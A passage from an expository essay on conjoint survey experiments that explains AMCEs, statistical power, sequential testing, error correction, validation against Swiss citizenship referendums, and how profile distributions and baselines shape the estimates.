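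The simplest version assumes that the effects of attributes add up without interacting, that an extra dollar matters equally at every price, and that everyone has the same weights. Researchers can relax these assumptions, but they have to decide how. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022), for example, describes a related logistic model in which respondents belong to several clusters, each with its own weights. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* warns that specifying such a model correctly is difficult when there are many attributes.

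The model fails for the respondent who flags posts. She tosses a coin when two posts match. Any positive weights that make a slur count for more than negative replies predict all her other choices correctly. Doubling those weights raises the predicted probability of these choices, so it always improves the fit. The best-fitting weights are therefore infinite and can't be used to calculate a dollar value or a sensible trade-off. Her AMCEs are still 0.50 for a slur and 0.25 for negative replies.

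The weights also depend on how consistently respondents answer. Noisier answers shrink all the weights by the same factor, so ratios such as the $25 for breakfast stay the same.

### Sample size, levels and false findings

The precision of an AMCE depends on how many profiles have each of the two levels being compared. If there are n profiles and D equally likely levels, each level appears on about n/D profiles. Respondents choose about half of all profiles, so the standard error is roughly

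SE ≈ √(D / 2n)

The approximation ignores the similarity among the same person's answers. For religion in the candidate experiment, with six levels and 3,466 profiles, it gives 0.029, close to the reported 0.03. For gender, with two levels, it gives 0.017.

An experiment's power is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. An experiment has 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level when the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. With two profiles per task, detecting an effect of size δ with this power takes about 2D/δ² tasks, where D is the number of levels the attribute has. For an effect of 0.05, that is about 1,600 tasks if the attribute has two levels and 4,800 if it has six. *Power Analysis for Conjoint Experiments* (Schuessler and Freitag, 2020) derives more general formulas that also cover interactions, and notes that researchers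 rarely plan their sample sizes explicitly.

Molitor and colleagues cite a review in which the middle half of published effects lay between 0.02 and 0.12. The middle half of experiments had between 3,000 and 11,000 completed tasks, and the attribute with the most levels typically had six. By the formula above, detecting an effect of 0.02 with six levels would take about 30,000 tasks, nearly three times the upper end of that range.

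Small experiments can miss small effects or misestimate them badly. With a standard error of 0.03, an estimate has to exceed about 0.06 in magnitude to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.02, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least about three times the true size, and some significant estimates will have the wrong sign. Adding levels to an attribute makes this worse because fewer profiles have each level.

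More levels also mean more comparisons, each of which can produce a false positive. The immigrant experiment compares 41 levels with a baseline. If none of the attributes had any effect, about two of these comparisons would still be significant at the 5 percent level, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 88 percent. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 41 tests, an estimate must be about 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant. By a similar standard, the effects of an Ivy League education, old age and selling cars on ratings in the candidate experiment would remain significant, but the penalties for being Mormon, evangelical or very rich, all about two standard errors, would not.

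### Stopping early

Answers to online surveys arrive continuously, so a researcher can check the results every day and stop once they are significant. This invalidates ordinary tests, because each check is another chance for a false positive. Molitor and colleagues simulated an experiment in which no attribute had an effect and tested one AMCE after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test was significant at some point in about 35 percent of the simulations.

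Their solution is to track a number that works like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. It starts at 1, and if the attribute has no effect, its expected value never exceeds 1 whenever the researcher stops. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. A researcher can check it as often as she likes and conclude that there is an effect once it reaches 20. In large samples it is approximately

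E = √(λ / (λ + G)) × exp(G z² / (2(λ + G)))

where G is the number of respondents so far and z is the usual estimate divided by its clustered standard error. The constant λ determines at which sample size the test is most sensitive, and the researcher must fix it before looking at the data. Even at the best sample size, an estimate has to be about three standard errors from zero, compared with two for someone who looks only once. The guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows, but in the simulations the rate of false positives stayed below 5 percent.

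When the true effect was twice the size the researcher had planned for, checking continuously and stopping early saved about 65 percent of the sample on average. Molitor and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 18,021 Europeans chose between asylum seekers. The effect of the reason for migrating was clear after about 400 respondents, but one country-of-origin effect took about 5,800. With the full sample, ordinary confidence intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while the new intervals did so for only 20. The method corrects only for checking one effect repeatedly, so researchers testing many effects still need a correction such as Bonferroni's.

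### Random errors in the answers

A larger sample doesn't remove the effect of careless answers. Suppose each respondent prefers one of the two profiles but reports the other with probability t, which is below one half. If p is the share of profiles with a given level that respondents truly prefer, the share they report choosing is

p(1 − t) + (1 − p)t = p(1 − 2t) + t

The first term on the left counts the correct reports of preferred profiles, and the second counts the profiles chosen by mistake. Subtracting the reported share for another level, with true share q, cancels the final t and leaves

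(p − q)(1 − 2t)

Random error therefore shrinks every AMCE to 1 − 2t times its true value and pulls every marginal mean towards 0.5. The derivation assumes that mistakes are unrelated to which profile a respondent prefers.

To measure t, Clayton and colleagues repeat the first task at the end of the experiment, with the two profiles switched. A respondent gives the same answer twice if she is right both times or wrong both times. If the two errors are independent, the probability of agreement is

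R = (1 − t)² + t² = 1 − 2t(1 − t)

Rearranging gives 1 − 2t = √(2R − 1). If 75 percent of repeated answers agree, the factor 1 − 2t is √0.5, or about 0.71, and t is about 0.15. An estimated AMCE of 0.10 then corresponds to a true AMCE of about 0.14. Dividing by this factor also enlarges the standard error, so the correction doesn't make a doubtful effect more certain.

Clayton and colleagues reran eight published political science experiments with new respondents. Their results closely matched the originals, but respondents gave the same answer to a repeated task only between 73.0 and 80.7 percent of the time, averaging 77 percent. By their formula, the true effects were about 28 to 47 percent larger than the estimates. None of the 9,472 respondents across all their surveys reported noticing the repeated task. For older experiments without a repeated task, they measure how often answers agree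 in pairs of tasks that differ in many or few attributes, then extrapolate to identical pairs. In all eight experiments, the extrapolated agreement was close to the agreement measured directly.

The correction is simplest if t is the same for every pair of profiles, but respondents might make more mistakes when the profiles are almost equally attractive. Clayton and colleagues tested this by measuring agreement separately for 48 pairs of news articles, in two samples, and found no systematic differences. But the first sample had only about 50 respondents per pair, so each agreement rate had a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the test could have missed moderate differences.

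Inconsistent answers also may not be mistakes. The respondent who flags posts makes no mistakes, but she tosses a coin when the posts match on both features, which happens in a quarter of pairs. If she saw the same pairs again, her answers would agree 87.5 percent of the time. The correction would treat this inconsistency as error and raise the slur's AMCE from 0.50 to 0.58, which is higher than any respondent could produce in that design.

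People who are nearly indifferent between two profiles may behave in much the same way. In their appendix, Clayton and colleagues accept that the correction would be wrong if inconsistency came entirely from random variation in how much people value the profiles. They consider this unlikely, partly because people in experiments often violate the standard theory of rational choice. But such violations don't show that someone who wavers between two similar profiles has misreported a fixed preference. A conditional logit already treats the wavering as part of the utility, so applying the correction as well would count the same inconsistency twice.

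## How the assumptions and the answers are checked

Researchers can make sure that a computer draws the profiles at random, but they can't make respondents forget earlier tasks or ignore which profile comes first. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore proposed five checks and applied them to the immigrant experiment. All five concern what happens inside the survey, so finding out whether people would choose the same way if their choice had consequences requires evidence about real decisions.

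### Tasks, positions and rows

If earlier tasks don't influence later answers, an attribute's AMCE should be about the same in every task. To test this, Hainmueller and colleagues regressed respondents' choices on indicators for the applicant's command of English, indicators for the task number, and the products of the two. The coefficients on the products measure how much the effect of English changes between tasks. An F-test gives the probability of changes at least this large if the true effect were constant.

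The same regression can test for profile-order effects if the researcher replaces the task number with an indicator for whether the profile came first or second. The researcher can use the attribute's row number instead to test whether respondents pay more attention to attributes listed near the top. The table below gives the results for using an interpreter instead of speaking fluent English, which lowered an applicant's probability of admission by 0.16 overall.

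| Parts of the data compared | Estimated penalty | p-value | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five tasks | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| First and second profile | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| The nine rows | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The p-values are consistent with a constant penalty, but the tests are weak. The last column uses the approximate standard error from the previous section to give the true difference that a comparison of two tasks, positions or rows would detect with 80 percent power. Even if the penalty differed between two tasks by two-thirds of its overall size, or between two rows by almost all of it, the comparison would have about a one in five chance of missing the difference.

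The tests also examine averages, so they can miss individual answers that violate the assumptions. Suppose a respondent cares more about English after seeing a fluent applicant and less after seeing one with an interpreter. Her answers then depend on earlier tasks, which the assumption rules out. But the earlier applicants are random, so these shifts can cancel out and leave the average effect of English the same in every task. A more direct check would compare the effect of English between respondents who had just seen different applicants.

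The AMCEs for the left and right positions can also be equal when a respondent favors one side. If the imaginary respondent who flags posts now breaks ties by flagging the post on the left, a slur raises the chance of a flag by 0.50 on either side, so comparing the two AMCEs doesn't reveal her habit. Counting her flags does, because she flags 62.5 percent of the posts on the left and 37.5 percent of those on the right. The habit doesn't change the pooled AMCE here, which is still 0.50, but researchers should compare both the AMCEs and the flag rates by side, whether the respondent is a person or a language model.

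The row test is meant to catch respondents who stop reading partway down a long table, since an attribute will then matter more when it is near the top. Hainmueller and colleagues found no sign that the penalty for having once entered the country without authorisation was larger when that attribute was near the top. They cite consumer research in which most people's decisions got worse only with more than ten attributes. A respondent might instead cope with a long table by looking for the two attributes she cares about most, wherever they are, and the row test would not detect this.

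### Balance of the randomisation

Even with random assignment, different groups of respondents can see different profiles by chance or because of bugs in the survey software. Researchers can check for this by comparing the profiles shown to different groups, such as men and women. They can also regress a characteristic of the respondents on all the profile attributes, which should not predict it. Hainmueller and colleagues did this with ethnocentrism and found no evidence that the attributes together predicted it (p = 0.69).

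Even if the software works perfectly, such a test will give a p-value below 0.05 one time in twenty, so a single failure doesn't prove there is a fault. A pass covers only the characteristics the researcher measured, and it isn't evidence of how respondents read or answered the tasks.

### Unusual profiles

Odd but possible profiles, like the French immigrant who entered without authorisation, don't bias the estimates, but respondents who see many of them might stop taking the survey seriously. Hainmueller and colleagues listed the combinations they considered atypical, including women who work in construction, and counted how many of each respondent's ten profiles contained one. They then estimated the AMCEs separately for respondents who saw zero to three, four or five, and six to nine such profiles. The results were similar in all three groups.

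They admit that their list was somewhat arbitrary, though small changes to it made little difference. The comparison also has no group guaranteed to see only ordinary applicants. If a few strange profiles are enough to make people careless, all three groups may have been similarly careless.

In *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*, Bansak and Jenke (2025) ran a more thorough test with 147 people, using a screen that recorded their gaze 60 times a second. Each person chose between political candidates in 60 tasks and between immigrants in another 60, with each set split into four blocks of 15. One block had no odd combinations, one had unusual but possible ones, one had implausible ones such as a medical doctor without a graduate degree, and one had both kinds. In the block with both kinds, 72 percent of the candidates and 79 percent of the immigrants had at least one odd combination.

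Bansak and Jenke had preregistered two opposite predictions, that confusing profiles might make people look longer or might make them give up, but neither happened to any important degree. Within blocks, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of odd combinations changed the measures of overall attention by less than 0.04 standard deviations. The AMCEs were also similar whether a profile contained many odd combinations or few. The only significant differences between the block with no odd combinations and the block with implausible ones involved levels that the researchers had changed, for example by replacing a janitor with a doctor.

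The participants were mostly students at one American university, and 79 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. People may also concentrate better at an eye-tracker than when answering at home. The test could have missed moderate changes in the AMCEs, because for an attribute with two levels, a comparison of two blocks has 80 percent power only for differences of about 0.06 or more.

This evidence eases the worry that odd profiles distract respondents, but it doesn't show whether a choice between doctors without the necessary schooling means anything. Bansak and Jenke also caution that if contradictions between attributes hardly affect people, they may be considering each attribute separately instead of picturing a whole person. It is unclear whether they do the same outside surveys.

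### Fatigue and shortcuts

In survey research, *satisficing* means giving an acceptable answer with little effort, for example by skimming the question or always picking the first option. Long and repetitive surveys encourage it, and conjoint experiments are repetitive by design. *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) tested how many attributes respondents can handle, and a companion study tested how many tasks they can handle.

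The companion study, in 2015, gave each respondent 30 tasks, five or six times as many as the two experiments in the 2014 paper. It recruited 4,921 respondents from Mechanical Turk and 1,613 from a commercial panel, Survey Sampling International. They chose between presidential candidates described by 4 to 20 attributes, always including education and party. The table shows the results for Mechanical Turk. Each AMCE has a standard error of about 0.01. R², the share of the variation in choices that education and party together explain, should fall if respondents stop paying attention.

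| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMCE of education | 0.186 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| AMCE of party | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| R² | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.075 |

Most of the decline happens between the first task and the second, too early for fatigue to be a likely cause. Perhaps people read the first table more carefully and then settle into a routine. From the second task on, the effects are nearly constant, and the commercial panel showed the same pattern. The assumption that effects are the same in every task is therefore not quite true, but pooling 30 tasks gives almost the same results as pooling ten.

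Testing the number of attributes is harder, because a new attribute can shrink the effects of the old ones even if everyone reads carefully. The effect of a candidate's party may include the effect of positions the profile leaves out, just as the effect of coming from Iraq may include the effect of an assumed religion. Bansak and colleagues call this *masking*.

To separate masking from satisficing, the team needed filler attributes that respondents wouldn't connect with the attributes of interest. They showed 2,489 people hypothetical US Senate candidates described by party, age, and positions on same-sex marriage and health care. The respondents then guessed other facts about the candidates, such as the name of their elementary school or which nineteenth-century president they were related to. The team counted a fact as filler if none of the four attributes changed the guesses by more than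 7 percentage points, and five of the 16 facts met this criterion.

In the main experiments, 4,097 people from Mechanical Turk and 2,786 from the commercial panel each chose between the two candidates in 15 pairs. The profiles had the four core attributes and up to 35 fillers, most of which the team had not tested but expected to be just as irrelevant. On Mechanical Turk, sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.198 without fillers and by at least 0.147 with them. Fillers made somewhat more difference to the panel's respondents, for whom the effect of agreeing on same-sex marriage fell from 0.190 without fillers to 0.122 with 35.

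A candidate's elementary school is easy to ignore, so the team repeated the experiment with hotel rooms and fillers that guests might care about, such as the pillow material. The 3,307 participants each made 15 choices between two rooms, and the effects shrank much more than they had with candidates.

| Change in the room | No fillers | 18 fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean view instead of mountain view | +0.175 | +0.082 |
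| King bed and small couch instead of queen bed and large couch | +0.098 | +0.037 |
| Paid fast internet instead of free standard internet | −0.303 | −0.131 |

Bansak and colleagues see this as good news, because the relative sizes of the effects stayed about the same and few studies use as many as 22 attributes. With six fillers, the effects kept at least two-thirds of their original size. The stable relative sizes are reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether guests care more about the internet or the view, but losing half the effect is serious for one who wants to know how much an ocean view matters.

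The team's assumption that satisficing explains the whole decline is also doubtful. When profiles differ in more attributes that people care about, each attribute determines fewer choices. If only replies varied in the earlier example, the imaginary respondent would flag the post with negative replies whenever the two posts differed in them, and the AMCE of negative replies would be 0.50. When slurs also vary, it falls to 0.25, even though she reads everything and doesn't connect the two attributes. The hotel respondents, however, also rated each room separately, and the effects on the ratings shrank in a similar way. This counts against the explanation for the hotels, because extra attributes don't automatically shrink effects on ratings unless people stretch the scale to fit a wider range of rooms.

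### Swiss referendums as a benchmark

Even attentive respondents may choose differently in a survey, where nothing depends on their answer, than in a real decision. Some critics conclude that social scientists should study only what people do. Hainmueller and colleagues reply that this objection applies to every survey experiment, and that a table of competing facts is at least closer to many real decisions than a question about one fact. Their reply doesn't show that conjoint results match behaviour. To test that, researchers need to compare the results with a real decision in which they know what information people had.

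*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) uses Swiss citizenship referendums as a real-world benchmark. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, including age, sex, education, country of origin, language skills and how well the person had integrated. They voted on each applicant by secret ballot, and anyone with more yes than no votes became a citizen. Voters decided on thousands of applicants.

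The researchers regressed the rejection rate on the facts in the leaflets. Country of origin mattered by far the most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had rejection rates 15 to 19 percentage points higher than those of otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. High education lowered the rate by about 3 points, while sex, age and time in the country made almost no difference.

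In 2014 the team surveyed 1,979 citizens whom they had sampled at random from the same municipalities. To approximate the original voters, they analysed only those who were at least 30 and said they had voted in such referendums, and weighted them to match Swiss voters' demographics. Each respondent completed ten tasks with hypothetical applicants who varied in seven attributes, listed in the same order as in the leaflets. The team randomly assigned respondents to one of five designs:

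- A *single vignette* described one applicant in a short paragraph, and respondents accepted or rejected the applicant. This was closest to the real leaflets.
- A *paired vignette* showed two such paragraphs, and respondents accepted or rejected each applicant.
- A *single conjoint* presented one applicant as a table.
- A *paired conjoint* presented two applicants side by side in a table, and respondents could accept both, one or neither.
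- A *paired conjoint with forced choice* used the same table, but respondents had to choose exactly one applicant.

The team also gave the forced-choice version to students and staff at a large public university in Zurich.

The table compares the 21 attribute effects from each design with those from the referendums. The correlation is between two sets of predictions of how often voters would reject each real applicant, one based on the survey's effects and the other on the referendum effects. The last column gives the share of respondents who accepted every applicant.

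| Design | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Correlation | Accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | not possible |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Forced choice, students and staff | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | not possible |

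The paired conjoint came closest to the voters' choices on every measure. It reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, though its respondents favoured applicants born in Switzerland and those with perfect German more than the voters had. The forced-choice version also reproduced the penalty for origin but greatly exaggerated the advantage of being born in Switzerland, which accounts for its largest gap from the voters' choices.

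The average gap is a lenient measure and separates the designs less well than the correlations do. Most of the 21 effects in the referendums were small, so a survey that found no effects would still have a fairly small average gap. The single vignette had an average gap of only 4 points, yet it missed the main finding, because none of its effects for country of origin was distinguishable from zero.

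Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto think the paired designs did better because comparing two people kept respondents engaged. Respondents who accept everyone without reading shrink every estimated effect towards zero, and the effects of origin were smaller in the designs where more people accepted everyone. Respondents in the paired designs also spent about 60 percent more time on the tasks. But they judged 20 applicants instead of ten, so they spent less time on each one and had more chances to reject somebody. The two paired designs had the same number of applicants, so comparing them avoids this problem, and the one that used a table did better than the one that used paragraphs.

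Voters rejected 37 percent of applicants, and none of the designs that let respondents accept or reject freely predicted that rate accurately. The paired conjoint predicted 21 percent. The forced choice came closer only because it fixes the rate at 50 percent. A conjoint experiment can therefore show which applicants do better without accurately predicting how often applicants are accepted.

Respondents in the university sample penalised German and Austrian applicants by 10 and 8 points relative to Dutch ones, but did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. The researchers conclude that a survey sample has to resemble the population of interest. These respondents may have different preferences from the people who voted in those municipalities, and there was no referendum among students to compare their answers with, so the result doesn't show that they misreported their preferences.

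This was a hard test in some ways, because more than ten years separated the votes from the survey and respondents might have wanted to hide discrimination by origin. In the most important respect, though, the benchmark was unusually favourable, because the real decision was very similar to a survey question. Voters read a short list of facts about a stranger and ticked a box in private, and the researchers could copy almost everything the voters had been told. A conjoint experiment about hiring or a presidential election leaves out much of what influences the real choice, because employers meet the applicants and voters see years of news coverage.

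### Other comparisons with behaviour

Later evidence suggests that the Swiss result doesn't hold everywhere. Möller and Petzold's *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* reviewed 16 studies that compared answers to vignettes with what people did, in areas such as hiring, moving home, corporate compliance and digital privacy. Where acting had few drawbacks or social norms were weak, the surveys often identified the right causes but overstated how many people would act. Where norms were strong and acting had serious drawbacks, as in hiring discrimination and compliance with regulations, the surveys were wrong about both.

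The Swiss votes only partly fit this pattern. There was a strong norm against discrimination, but secret voting had no consequences for the voter, even if it did for the applicant. Möller and Petzold also derived their explanation from the 16 studies it explains, and many explanations would fit so few cases, so new studies would have to test theirs.

Even a direct comparison with real purchases can be hard to interpret. Franceschinis, Scarpa and colleagues (2025) asked the members of couples to make hypothetical choices separately in an online survey. Each couple then chose together which cheeses to buy, with real money at stake. The joint purchases followed a substantially different decision process from the individual survey answers. But the second stage introduced both real money and joint decisions, so it is unclear how much of the difference arose because the survey choices were hypothetical.

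### Socially desirable answers

In the 2012 candidate experiment, race had almost no effect. Respondents may not have cared about race, or they may have hidden that they did. Conjoint experiments are supposed to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, by giving respondents other reasons to cite for their choices. The Swiss study offers some indirect support for this, since respondents in the paired conjoint discriminated by origin about as much as voters had in a secret ballot.

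*Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?* (Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto, 2021) tested the claim by comparing an ordinary conjoint experiment with a version in which the two profiles differed only in the sensitive attribute, so respondents could not attribute their choice to another difference. Respondents may also pay more attention to the sensitive attribute when it is the only one that varies, so the study included a control condition to remove this effect.

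Horiuchi and colleagues ran the comparison in two studies, one on environmental conservation and one on candidates for Congress. In both, the ordinary design appeared to reduce the bias by an amount about two-thirds as large as the sensitive attribute's AMCE. If the AMCE were 0.09, for example, the reduction would be about 0.06. Nobody knows how much bias remained, so this doesn't mean that the design removed two-thirds of it. They also call their results exploratory and note that the estimates change somewhat with the statistical model.

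A conjoint experiment's protection against social desirability bias may depend on its design. In *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments*, Dahl randomly assigned 7,059 respondents across two studies to three types of conjoint design. The designs differed in how noticeable the sensitive attributes were and how easily respondents could justify an inappropriate answer. These differences affected what respondents inferred from the task, so researchers can't assume that every conjoint experiment hides its sensitive attribute equally well.

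## What an average effect does and does not say about preferences

Even when respondents read carefully and answer honestly, an AMCE reduces all their preferences to one number. That number depends on how many people favour a level and how much the level matters to them, so a small group with strong views can outweigh a large group with weak ones.

### When the average and the majority disagree

Suppose five voters choose between two candidates, each of whom may or may not be a veteran and either supports or opposes a new tax, with all four combinations equally likely. Three of the voters want the tax and choose the candidate who supports it, or the veteran if the candidates agree about the tax. The other two choose the candidate who isn't a veteran, and consider the tax only if both candidates are veterans or neither is.

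Each voter follows the same kind of rule as the imaginary respondent who flags posts, so the individual effects are the same size as hers. Being a veteran raises a candidate's probability of being chosen by 0.25 for each of the three voters and lowers it by 0.50 for each of the two. The AMCE is

(3 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.50) / 5 = −0.05

Three out of five of these voters would choose a veteran over an otherwise identical candidate, so it would be wrong to conclude that most of them dislike veterans.

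Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik made this argument in general form in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022). They showed that when all profiles are equally likely, the AMCE combines people's preferences as a Borda count does. Under this voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. The respondent who flags posts would give three points to a post with a slur and negative replies, two to a post with only a slur, one to a post with only negative replies, and none to a clean post. Posts with slurs average 2.5 points and posts without them 0.5. Dividing the difference by four, the number of possible profiles, gives the slur's AMCE of 0.50.

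With more attributes, some people can influence the average far more than others. Ten attributes with two levels each allow 1,024 profiles. If someone considers an attribute only when the other nine are tied, its effect for that person is 1/1,024. If someone decides by that attribute first, its effect is 0.50, so one such person cancels out 512 people who consider it last and prefer the opposite level.

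An AMCE has to be large to prove that a majority of respondents favours a level. For an attribute with two equally likely levels, no individual effect can exceed 0.50, so if a share f of respondents favours a level, its AMCE is at most 0.50 × f. An AMCE of 0.10 therefore shows only that at least 20 percent of respondents favour the level. The AMCE has to exceed 0.25 to guarantee a majority, and most published effects are much smaller than that.

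### Vote shares and winners

Abramson and colleagues concluded that AMCEs provide little information about the questions that interest political scientists. In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) accept the mathematics but reject this conclusion. They point out that the AMCE equals an attribute's average effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote. In the example, being a veteran lowers a randomly drawn candidate's expected vote share by an average of 5 percentage points.

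This follows from the definition of the AMCE. The average of the voters' potential outcomes for a pair of candidates is the share who would vote for the first. The result holds however voters weigh the attributes, as long as the respondents represent the electorate and the profiles represent the candidates who might run. Bansak and colleagues also extend the Borda result to attributes that are correlated or have unequal probabilities, provided that the computer draws the two profiles in a pair independently.

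They argue that the measure should account for the strength of a preference because real candidates differ in many ways at once. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate, other things being equal. A count of preferences would then find a huge majority for right-handedness, but its AMCE would be close to zero because handedness would hardly ever decide anyone's vote. The average effect of a medicine also depends on the size of each patient's response, so a few saved lives can outweigh mild side effects in many patients.

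But an attribute can affect a candidate's vote share and her chance of winning in opposite directions. The three voters in the example who want the tax always agree, so they decide every election. Being a veteran therefore raises a candidate's probability of winning by 0.25 while lowering her expected vote share by 0.05. Bansak and colleagues themselves warn researchers not to read an AMCE as an effect on the probability of winning or as evidence of what the majority prefers.

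Both of these other quantities are harder to estimate. With eight attributes of two levels each, a woman and a man can face each other in about 16,000 different contests. A thousand respondents with 20 tasks each would provide barely more than one answer per contest, so researchers need a statistical model to predict the winners. In simulations by Bansak and colleagues, such models worked reasonably well. Estimating the share of voters who prefer a level worked badly, because it requires classifying each respondent from a few noisy answers. Bansak and colleagues suggest asking people about the attribute instead.

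Abramson and colleagues are right that an AMCE does not reveal what most people prefer, and Bansak and colleagues are right that it measures something of interest in elections. Bansak and colleagues support their view with a review of 82 articles on voting, 87 percent of which studied vote shares or individual vote choices. But the review covers voting research in general, and people who run conjoint experiments may have other aims. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a website about political science research, Ganter objects that many of them want to describe preferences, for which a causal effect is the wrong quantity. A platform can use AMCEs to predict which posts its users will flag, but it needs a different measure to find out whether most users would support a rule against such posts.

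### How the mix of profiles changes the effect

The AMCE also depends on the profile distribution the researcher chooses. In the earlier example, half of the posts contained a slur, which would be unusual on a real platform. The table shows what happens when slurs become rarer while the respondent keeps following the same rule. Negative replies still appear on half of the posts with a slur and half of those without.

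| Posts with a slur | Pairs that match on slurs | AMCE of negative replies | AMCE of a slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The respondent considers replies only when both posts contain a slur or neither does. If 10 percent of posts contain slurs, the probability of this is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the AMCE of negative replies is 0.82 × 0.50 = 0.41. The slur's AMCE doesn't change, because a slur has the same average effect whether or not the competing post contains one.

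The first and last rows describe the same person, but a reader might conclude from the first that slurs matter twice as much as replies, and from the last that they matter about equally.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed political science articles published between 2014 and 2018 and found that 88 percent used the uniform distribution, which gives all levels equal probabilities. Fewer than 4 percent gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text. Hainmueller and colleagues had recommended the uniform distribution as a default but had also asked researchers to justify whichever distribution they used.

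De la Cuesta and colleagues propose estimating a *population AMCE*, which averages over a distribution that the researcher chooses to match the question, such as the attributes of real politicians. It differs from the uniform AMCE only if the attribute's effect depends on other attributes, including those of the competing profile, and if the two distributions differ. There are three ways to build the chosen distribution into the experiment:

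- Researchers who know how often each combination of attributes occurs can draw whole profiles with those probabilities.
- If they know only how common each level is, they can draw each attribute separately with realistic probabilities. This gives the right answer if no interaction involves more than two attributes.
- If they care about one or two attributes, they can draw those with equal probabilities and everything else realistically. This avoids having very few profiles with a rare level.

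They tested the idea on an experiment by Ono and Burden (2019), in which 1,583 Americans each judged ten pairs of candidates for Congress or president. Each profile had 13 attributes, and all levels of an attribute were equally likely, so two-thirds of the Republican candidates were pro-choice or neutral on abortion. Of the 296 real Republican legislators, one was pro-choice and two were neutral.

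With the uniform distribution, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points, which is effectively zero. It lowered the chance by 1.98 points when the profiles resembled Republican legislators and raised it by 5.69 points when they resembled Democratic ones. For presidential candidates, being a woman lowered the chance by 2.42 points with the uniform distribution, and realistic profiles made little difference because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes.

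The estimates for Congress are less certain than they look. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the original answers, treated it as the truth and simulated what an experiment with realistic profiles would find. The 95 percent interval for the Democratic profiles, from 4.13 to 7.25, therefore leaves out the uncertainty about the model. When they estimated the effects directly from the original data, for both offices together, they got −2.87 points for Republican profiles and +2.84 for Democratic ones, and both intervals included zero. The realistic profiles also resembled elected legislators, who may differ from the candidates who lost.

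Adjusting an old experiment to a new distribution makes its estimates less precise. Suppose slurs appeared in half the posts in the original experiment, and a researcher now wants the effect of replies when only 10 percent of posts contain slurs. She can give each post with a slur a weight of 0.2 and each post without one a weight of 1.8, and weight each pair by the product of its two posts' weights. The weighted data are about as informative as 37 percent of the original sample. With a dozen attributes to adjust, the loss can be far greater.

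De la Cuesta and colleagues avoid some of this loss by fitting a model that includes interactions between pairs of attributes. But that model would miss the change in the table, because whether replies matter depends on the slurs in both posts together, which is a three-way interaction. If the other post is ignored, the effect of replies is 0.25 whether or not a given post contains a slur, so the model would predict 0.25 for every distribution. Drawing slurs with realistic probabilities from the start gives the correct 0.41.

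The chosen distribution doesn't have to be realistic. De la Cuesta and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Peterson (2017) that varied how much respondents learned about candidates. They compared a setting in which each fact appeared 20 percent of the time with one in which it appeared 80 percent. Learning more weakened respondents' preference for candidates of their own party, mainly because of what they learned about the candidates' positions on abortion and government spending.

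### Comparing groups of respondents

Researchers often estimate AMCEs separately for groups such as men and women, and treat any difference between the estimates as a difference in preferences. Leeper and colleagues show that this can be misleading, because every AMCE is measured relative to a baseline level, and the groups may view that baseline differently. The table gives invented marginal means for candidates from three professions, each equally common.

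| Profession | Chosen by younger respondents | Chosen by older respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Farmer | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Car dealer | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Younger and older respondents both choose farmers 55 percent of the time, but the researcher's choice of baseline decides which group seems to favour farmers more. If lawyers are the baseline, the AMCE of being a farmer is +0.15 for younger respondents and −0.05 for older ones, so the young seem to like farmers more. If car dealers are the baseline, it is 0 for the young and +0.20 for the old, so the old seem to like them more.

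Leeper and colleagues found this problem in published articles. They recommend comparing marginal means, which have no baseline, and using an F-test to check whether the groups differ at all. The test compares two regressions, one in which each level's effect can differ by group and one in which the effects are the same for everyone. Its result doesn't depend on the baseline either.

The AMCEs in the example correctly show that changing a candidate's occupation from lawyer to farmer helps her among the young and hurts her among the old. It is a mistake to interpret this as a comparison of how much the two groups like farmers.

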